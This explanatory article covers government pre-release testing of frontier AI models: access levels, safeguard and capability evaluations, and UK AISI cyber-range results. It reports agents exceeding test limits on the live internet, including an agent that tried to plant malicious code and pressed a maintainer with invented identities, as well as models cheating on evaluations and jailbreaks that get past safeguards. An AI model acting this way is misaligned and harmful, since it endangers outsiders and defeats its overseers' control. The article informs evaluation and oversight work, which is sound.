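# Government access to frontier AI models: what it can achieve for preparedness, its legal and civil-liberties limits, and which states can use it

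## What government access to AI models is, and how it began

Government access to AI models is a state body's ability to examine, run or hold an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a company has built. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The form that has drawn most attention is early access, in which government staff test a model before its developer releases it, so that officials learn of a dangerous ability before criminals or hostile states can use it. The two best-known testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Department of Commerce. Both depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

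### Weights, training and release

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. In training, the developer's computers run the model on enormous amounts of text, code and images, measure how far each prediction is from the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further on instructions and practice tasks, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant. Because the model's abilities emerge from training rather than being designed individually, even the developer has to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

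Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, but the resulting weights can be copied like any other large file. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to do things its developer never intended.

Most of the leading American developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. They can later restrict the service, add protections or withdraw it. An open-weight release publishes the weights themselves, and no one can recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testing before release is therefore the last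 chance to keep an open-weight model's dangerous abilities out of circulation, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still act on what later tests find.

### Safeguards, and the two kinds of test

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are trained into the model's weights, so that it refuses certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that read each question and answer and block the ones they classify as dangerous. Neither kind necessarily removes the underlying ability, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to explain it.

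A capability evaluation measures what a model can do without safeguards, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is for a user to get past them. If a model refuses a chemistry question, the tester learns about its refusal training, not its knowledge of chemistry. Recording that refusal as inability would be a false negative if the model does have the dangerous capability. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI copies of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

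A chemistry test from autumn 2026 shows how far measurements of capability and safeguards can differ. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, developed the test, called DualChem, in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the main results. The test has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, each with both harmless and harmful applications, and Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. On capability, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. On safeguards, models that had recognised a question as open to misuse still answered it in most cases, and their readiness to answer did not follow the balance of risk and benefit.

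These are the company's own figures, and a score on written questions is only an indirect measure of uplift, which is what officials want to know. Uplift is how much further a person gets with the model than with the knowledge they already had. Measuring it directly would mean comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

Developers now also build agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line and left to work through a long series of steps with little supervision. A test of an agent has to cover what it does as well as what it writes, including things nobody asked it to do.

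### Four meanings of "access"

In public debate, "access" covers four arrangements that give a government quite different powers. Reports of the first American agreements confused them. The headline of *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the two companies as "Handing Over Frontier Models For Testing". According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the companies had agreed to a framework for the institute "to receive access to major new models" before and after release. A tester can have that kind of access while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

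The most important form of government access for preparedness is testing. Officials, or specialists working for them, run the model to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards work. What they can see ranges from the model's answers alone to its full internal workings.

Under a second arrangement, the government receives documents about a model, such as safety plans, the developer's own test results or incident reports, and does not need to run the model itself. Several American states have passed laws that require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At the federal level, reporting is mostly voluntary. On 16 October 2026, CAISI and two security agencies published guidance that encourages companies to report cases in which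 an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's controls, as well as near-misses, according to the National Law Review. These reports can cover events during a training run, months before any outside tester sees the model, but they include only what the developer noticed and chose to write down.

Governments also use AI models as customers. America.gov, the federal services portal that the White House launched on 29 September 2026, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer the public's questions, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A department can use a model this way every day without examining whether it is dangerous.

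Official texts use the word "access" for both testing models and using them, which makes the two easy to confuse. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. One clause directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get "access" to powerful models, where appropriate, to defend their own networks. Another provides for developers to give the federal government "access" to such models before releasing them to others. The first kind of access helps a rural hospital find holes in its software but gives it no role in judging whether the model is safe.

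Holding a model's weights would give a government the most far-reaching access. It could run the model without the developer seeing what it did, retrain it, remove its refusals and keep it indefinitely, though it would have to guard the weights against theft. Any state with enough computing power can already use and modify open-weight models in these ways. Holding the weights of the leading American companies' closed models would go far beyond testing them, and the word "weights" does not appear in Executive Order 14409. The agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 support testing in classified environments, but the NIST announcement does not specify where the weights would be kept during such a test.

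A government can have one of these without the others. It may buy a chatbot for its tax office but be unable to test it, or read a long safety report on a model that its staff have never run.

### How early access began

Governments accepted a role in safety testing the next generation of models at the first global AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute that year, and the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute after an executive order by President Biden, and on 29 August 2024 announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Jackson describes as not legally binding. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become CAISI. CAISI announced further agreements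 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and four weeks later Executive Order 14409 required agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to models before release. In autumn 2026 "super intelligence" replaced "AI" in the names of American agencies.

The American institute's stated purpose changed more than its practice did. In 2024 it spoke of advancing "the science of AI safety". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticized censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and gave the renamed centre tasks that included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It also kept evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among the centre's tasks. The centre went on testing models, although many had expected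 it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, as Axios recalled in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and had renegotiated the two agreements of 2024 to fit its new instructions.

### The agencies and their names

CAISI was originally named the US AI Safety Institute, and it appears in documents from October 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest change followed an order of 29 September 2026, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order requires the executive branch to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI".

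Croxton (2026) points out in *Super Intelligence* that "super intelligence" was already a term of art, which researchers commonly use for a system that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task. MeriTalk reports that the order applies the term to everything covered by the existing legal definition of AI, including quite ordinary software. An agency with "super intelligence" in its title therefore need not be dealing with superhuman machines. Older documents keep their wording, so Executive Order 14409 still uses the term "AI". The list of the centre's duties that NIST displayed in November 2026 is almost identical to the June 2025 list, with "SI" replacing "AI".

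Its position in government is less settled. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On 8 November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

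Two American security agencies share the work. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence, breaks codes and protects classified networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA also has its own AI unit, the Super Intelligence Security Center. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps private operators of power, water and hospitals protect theirs. Evaluators from across government can take part in CAISI's tests and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, a standing group of specialists.

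Britain's institute has changed its name only once, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it kept the initials AISI. In a document from 2024, "AISI" can mean either the British or the American body.

### Why 2026 made the matter urgent

By 2026 frontier models could carry out serious cyberattacks. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems without permission (*After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Hindustan Times).

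Neither development settles how much governments should see, or when. An early warning is of little use unless someone can repair the weak points before attackers obtain a similar model. Access must also have limits, because the same access that lets an official look for dangers could expose a company's most valuable property or give a security service a new means of surveillance. Early access is also of little use to a government that has nobody able to run the test.

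## What testers are given: the model, information and time

A developer that agrees to early access still decides how much of the model testers can use, what to tell them about it, and how long they have to test it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat these as three dimensions of access, because a developer can allow a lot of one and little of another. Their taxonomy covers all outside evaluators, from government institutes to non-profit groups. They built it in January 2026 from published reports, so unpublished arrangements may go further.

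### How much of the model testers can see

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It scores every candidate for the next token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token using those probabilities. It calculates the scores through many layers, and the intermediate results are called activations.

Testers without access before release have to wait for the commercial product, with its refusals, filters and limits on the number of requests. This poses no risk to the developer, but officials learn of a dangerous ability only when everyone else can use it.

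With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. A generous version also includes the model's chain of thought (the working text it writes before an answer), copies from several points in training, and permission to switch the filters off. Testers can find many dangerous abilities this way, as well as jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards). However, they cannot see the model's internal workings, and they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Black-box access poses comparatively little risk to the developer, though outsiders have used ordinary interfaces to extract training data and to train cheaper imitations of a model.

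Grey-box access also gives testers some of the model's internals. They may see the probability of each token, choose how the model picks among candidate tokens, read the scores that the filters assign, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that no prompt revealed. This access creates risks for the developer, because token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and a tester's record of successful attacks would be useful to a criminal who obtained it.

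White-box access gives testers everything, including all activations, the filters, and the gradients, which show how the result would change if any number inside the model changed slightly. Testers can alter the model's internal state as it runs or retrain the model towards any objective. They can look for internal signs of lying, or for an ability that the model conceals. This level of access is the riskiest for the developer, because a tester might reconstruct some of the weights. Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open-weight models. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

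How much deeper access helps depends on what the auditor is testing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits while varying the auditor's level of access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the neural network used for auditing. Extra queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when the auditor was estimating whether small classifiers treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internals was decisive when the auditor had to tell whether a developer had passed on the model's real answer or its answer to a different input. When the auditor was trying to detect lies by four open-weight language models, access to one hidden layer was crucial, and access to more layers mattered much less.

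Goyal and colleagues conclude that a developer and an auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that a backdoor remains very hard to find from outside, however much documentation the testers have. None of the simulated audits measured a dangerous capability, so they do not show how much white-box access would add to a test of, for example, weapons knowledge.

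### Copies with the safeguards off

A developer can supply a safeguards-off version by switching off the filters around the finished model, which leaves its trained refusals in place, or by providing a "helpful-only" copy that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. A capability evaluation needs a copy with neither filters nor trained refusals.

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests, reports a test of whether the model could run a covert online influence campaign. The finished model refused the tasks, so its response didn't show whether it could do them. The helpful-only version attempted them but performed well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own, which is evidence that the model lacks the ability.

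The results of a test with safeguards on may also stop holding, because users find new jailbreaks after release and thieves who took the weights could train the refusals away. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI can sign, therefore calls for evaluators to have access, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety measures.

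Giving testers a model without its safeguards is dangerous because a dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one can lose control of it. In 2026, some agents took unauthorised actions against real targets during UK AISI cyber tests with internet access on and the developer's cyber safeguards off (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening containment and monitoring.

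### Querying a model and holding its weights

When testers work through an interface, the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model, monitor their use and close their accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that the developer loses all of these controls over any downloaded copy.

Removing the refusals from such a copy is cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers did something similar to a closed model through its fine-tuning interface, but the provider of a closed model can notice this and cut off access.

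Toh and Jain argue against publishing frontier weights. A government that kept a copy in a guarded laboratory would not be publishing them, but the developer would still lose its controls over that copy, and a thief who took it would have as much as an open-weight release provides. Under the European code, developers commit to register every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, encrypt the files and restrict entry to the buildings. A copy in a ministry would add another site to that register.

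Having their own copy of a model gives government testers independence, including certainty that nobody has changed the model between two tests. Most tests do not require a copy, though, and an interface can provide some white-box tools without the developer transferring the weights.

### What testers learn about the model

Charnock and colleagues divide the useful information into four kinds and describe a minimal, a substantial and a comprehensive degree of disclosure for each.

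- **Training data.** At the minimum, testers learn which topics the developer excluded and which dual-use topics, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful applications, it kept. At the most, they get a breakdown of the whole dataset and can search it. If they know that a model learned from a large amount of virology, they know where to look.
- **Deployment.** The minimum is the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it) and a list of the tools it can use. More detail covers the software that turns the model into an agent, which can raise its performance considerably without any change to the weights.
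- **The developer's own tests.** Disclosure runs from a bare assurance to full reports and transcripts. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, once received an assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.
- **Safeguards.** Testers may receive only a list of the measures in place, or may learn how the filters work, how often they fail and at what score they block a request.

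The risk of disclosure depends on what is shared. A competitor could copy the methods for selecting data, transcripts of biology tests may contain hazardous details, and an attacker who knows a filter's exact threshold knows how far they can go without being blocked. Developers have shared the most about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and the filters' scores. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had shared more than the minimum about its training data.

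### How long testers get

The European code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. The 30-day window in US policy is about as long, if it counts calendar days. Many tests before 2026 were much shorter. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, UK AISI says it received an early copy of the model on 22 September 2025. Charnock and colleagues give the institute's testing window as less than a week in one passage and one week in another. They also report one week for Claude Sonnet 4.

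In one to three weeks, testers can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design a test for the new model, build software that lets it perform at its best, or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. UK AISI therefore described its work on Sonnet 4.5 as preliminary, and Anthropic acknowledged that the institute had written up its findings "on fairly short notice". False negatives are most likely under these conditions, because a model that needed a better prompt or tool looks the same as one that lacks the ability.

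Longer windows were rare in early 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that independent groups seldom got access to a model more than a few weeks before launch. It describes testing by CAISI and UK AISI as deeper than most. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had allowed more than 20 business days.

Government testing continued to appear in system cards during 2026. Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model) with CAISI among its biological risk evaluations. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 has a section on UK AISI's testing of the model's cyber safeguards.

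UK AISI had no time to test some models before their release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute first. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The same article reports that UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October the British AI minister said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

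### How many attempts a test needs

Time and computing power matter partly because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a model can complete a certain cyberattack in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, testers who stop after ten will miss the ability about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). They need 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5% (0.95^59 ≈ 0.049).

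If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who can retry without penalty has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

A few successes also leave the true rate very uncertain. If a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, the estimated rate is 30%, but the exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten about one time in forty, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as often. Two models that scored 2 and 4 out of 10 could easily be equally capable. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to roughly 21% to 40%.

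Running 59 attempts at a short question takes minutes. If an agent works for eight hours on each attempt, they take almost 20 days one after another, or eight hours if the developer provides enough computing to run them all at once. When a model has to choose between four answers, a tester who can see its token probabilities can read the probability of the right answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated samples. Token probabilities help much less with a long task that a model can complete in thousands of different ways.

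Real attempts are rarely independent. If a faulty tool or a badly worded instruction causes every failure, the sixtieth attempt will fail like the first. Testers need time to read the transcripts and find such faults.

### Three levels of access and the European code

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into Access Levels 1 to 3 (AL1, AL2 and AL3). Each level includes the one before it.

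| Level | The model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the code, according to Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including helpful-only versions, copies from during training, chains of thought and filters that testers can switch off | Minimal, with fuller details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on testers' own data, token probabilities, control over sampling and the filters' responses | Adds detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
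| AL3 | Adds all activations and gradients, retraining towards any objective and full access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a model whose abilities have changed so much that the decision to release it depends on the test results. They think the companies can already provide AL2.

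The three standards come from the code's definition of "appropriate", which means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing serious risks. A developer may meet this definition through best practice (what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks), the state of the art (the forefront of research, beyond best practice) or something more innovative. The code does not specify which kinds of access meet each standard, so the mapping is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation. They accept that best practice may not be enough to comply.

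The European Commission's text lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators should have "as appropriate", so a serious enough risk might require them even though the paper places them at AL3. The paper is stricter on time, because it turns the code's example of 20 business days into a minimum. The week testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore fall short of AL1 even if they had received everything else on the list.

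The code also exempts a developer from bringing in outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. The commitment covers independent evaluators in general, so it does not give any government testing institute a right of access to the model.

### Developers' objections, and safer ways to give access

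The most serious objection to giving testers access is the risk of theft and leaks. A tester's laptop or account gives thieves another way to reach the model, which is the developer's most valuable property, and evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Access also takes staff time, because engineers have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visits. A month of testing can delay a launch, and the developer may keep changing the model during that time, so that the version released is not the one tested.

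The established way to protect a model's weights from theft is to keep them on the developer's servers and give testers access through an interface. Developers have let some outsiders use these interfaces to fine-tune a model or see its token probabilities. Testers also work on site, on a small scale. In March 2026 METR piloted what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work with a developer's live internal systems.

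Testers who work at a company's offices may still lack access to its model. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

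Charnock and colleagues propose other protections for AI testing that are common in banking, medicine and government computing. Testers would get accounts that expire on a set date and give access only to the material their task requires, and a log would record who connected and what they did. Developers could appoint one person to deal with testers and use standard terms to shorten negotiations.

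Secure enclaves remain largely a proposal for testing very large models. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer in which an agreed program can run without either side seeing the other's secrets. A government could use one to test a model with classified questions without revealing them to the developer, and the developer could allow tests on the model's internals without letting the government copy them. Existing systems need all parties online at the same time, and privacy tools of this kind are still too slow and cumbersome for reliable use on models of that size.

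The developer's security staff want to log what testers do, but testers want to keep their questions secret because a company that kept them could train its next model to pass. Under the European code, developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. A log of connections and file transfers can still protect the weights without recording the questions.

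Delay is harder to remove because testers need time to use what they receive, even if deeper access or better information can make a short window more productive. Developers can check whether a late change to the model matters. Anthropic compared the released version of Sonnet 4.5 with the copies it had shared earlier and found no significant differences in the behaviour under study, although this was the company's own comparison.

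Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh these drawbacks, since companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. But this shows only that companies find today's mostly shallow access worthwhile, and white-box testing of a closed frontier model would expose far more.

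## How a government test runs, and what tests have found

Government testers start with a harm that officials want to prevent and turn it into tasks a model can attempt. The best-documented tests of 2026 concern cyberattacks. UK AISI runs these on cyber ranges, which are imitation company networks it builds for a model to attack. Its test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows the usual steps.

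### One evaluation, step by step

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a threat scenario in which an intruder with access to a company's network tries to take control of all of it. UK AISI divided this attack into 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to full takeover, and built a cyber range for it named The Last Ones.

The testers also set narrower tasks called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, so a model can do well on them and still fail to complete an attack in the range.

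To elicit the model's abilities, the testers told it to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its results were still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised them. UK AISI later showed that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of individual models and how fast the frontier appears to move.

The institute ran Mythos Preview on the range ten times, and the model finished all 32 steps in three of those attempts. No earlier model had finished the range. Testers also count completed steps so that they can compare models that never finish. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

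The institute estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack. This indicates the size of the task, but the institute did not present the figure as the result of a timed trial, so it does not show how the model compares with any particular group of professionals.

Testers must decide what counts as success. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a correct answer does not prove that the model did the intended work. Refusals can make a score understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 60 questions on laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print. Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as successes. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80%, so the scoring rule determined whether the model exceeded it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested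 the same model, excluded refused questions from its calculations.

The testers then report to the developer, which can strengthen a safeguard, delay the release or publish a summary in its system card. If the developer changes the model, the testers may test it again. In May 2026 UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a copy saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts per copy, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance, although the Cooling Tower result also suggests improvement.

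Neither test visibly changed a release decision. Shah notes that Anthropic was already describing Mythos Preview as too powerful for general release. UK AISI claimed no part in that decision when it published the April results. The institute advised organisations to update their software, control access and keep logs.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

Early in 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but those tests are now mainly of historical interest. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the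 first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and a model solves it by gaining administrative control of the research systems. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency that advises organisations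 on cyber defence, helped review its security. Zero Energy has common business defences, including software that monitors each computer for signs of attack, and its builders planted no route to the goal.

In results UK AISI published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

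UK AISI's own review had missed a wrong router setting that let the models start further inside the network than intended, though without login details. The institute plans to correct this and to test starting positions both outside and inside the network. The range also had no security staff to notice an attack, no cloud services and no real users, and one important Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could break into a company from outside. But if GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position, the router fault cannot explain why it failed every time and the newer models never did.

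UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. That left little time for the findings to affect the release. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said the public version had stricter safeguards than the one the institute tested.

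The NCSC gave the clearest response, telling organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, also warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

### Weak safeguards and their repair

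Tests of safeguards have led to the clearest fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had reported to them. OpenAI said it took no more than one business day to fix security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its protections against biological misuse, and the company changed product settings, enforcement and filters in response. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after the testers found a general way around them, because blocking one example would have left the underlying weakness in place.

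A safeguard test gives the developer a specific flaw to fix, and the testers can then retry the same attack. The developer may learn only that the model is dangerous from a capability test, and removing an ability is much harder than fixing a filter.

UK AISI has also measured how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards in general. The time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). The specialists could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

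That figure does not separate the effect of government reports from that of the developers' own work. Safeguards that withstand a manual search for jailbreaks may also still fail against an automated one. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

CAISI's influence is harder to trace, because it has published little that would show what developers changed as a result of its evaluations.

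### When a test harms outsiders

UK AISI said in its December 2025 trends report that none of the models it tested had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, agents in one of AISI's tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. They found that agents had been acting outside the limits of a cyber evaluation since 25 July (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The institute stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

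The evaluation compared two ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, although most of its unsanctioned actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

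In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused, to accept it. Agents also left messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that several outcomes had depended on people being alert and that there was no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

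UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, so they did not escape from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope, but agents also exceeded the limits in some runs with correct instructions. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet.

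Private testers had similar incidents that summer. The testing company Irregular told OpenAI models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target. Anthropic found four incidents in evaluations built by one outside partner, also after a configuration error. Public and private testers face the same danger when they run capable agents without safeguards. The consequences may be more awkward for a government, because it would have exposed the public to the kind of attack it was trying to prevent.

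This finding led to more visible changes in testing practice than in the models. UK AISI said its staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and that it would add monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. It ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on scope, isolation and stop conditions with outside testers. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations.

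Stricter containment reduces the danger to outsiders but can make a test less realistic. An agent that cannot download a tool may fail at something a criminal with an internet connection could do, so testers may underestimate the model's capabilities.

### Testing what a model does unasked

After the July incident, UK AISI tested whether a newer model would also exceed its limits. It ran a pre-release copy of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with its cyber classifiers off, and gave it a security test with a defined scope. The testers then counted the runs in which the model went outside that scope and completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on.

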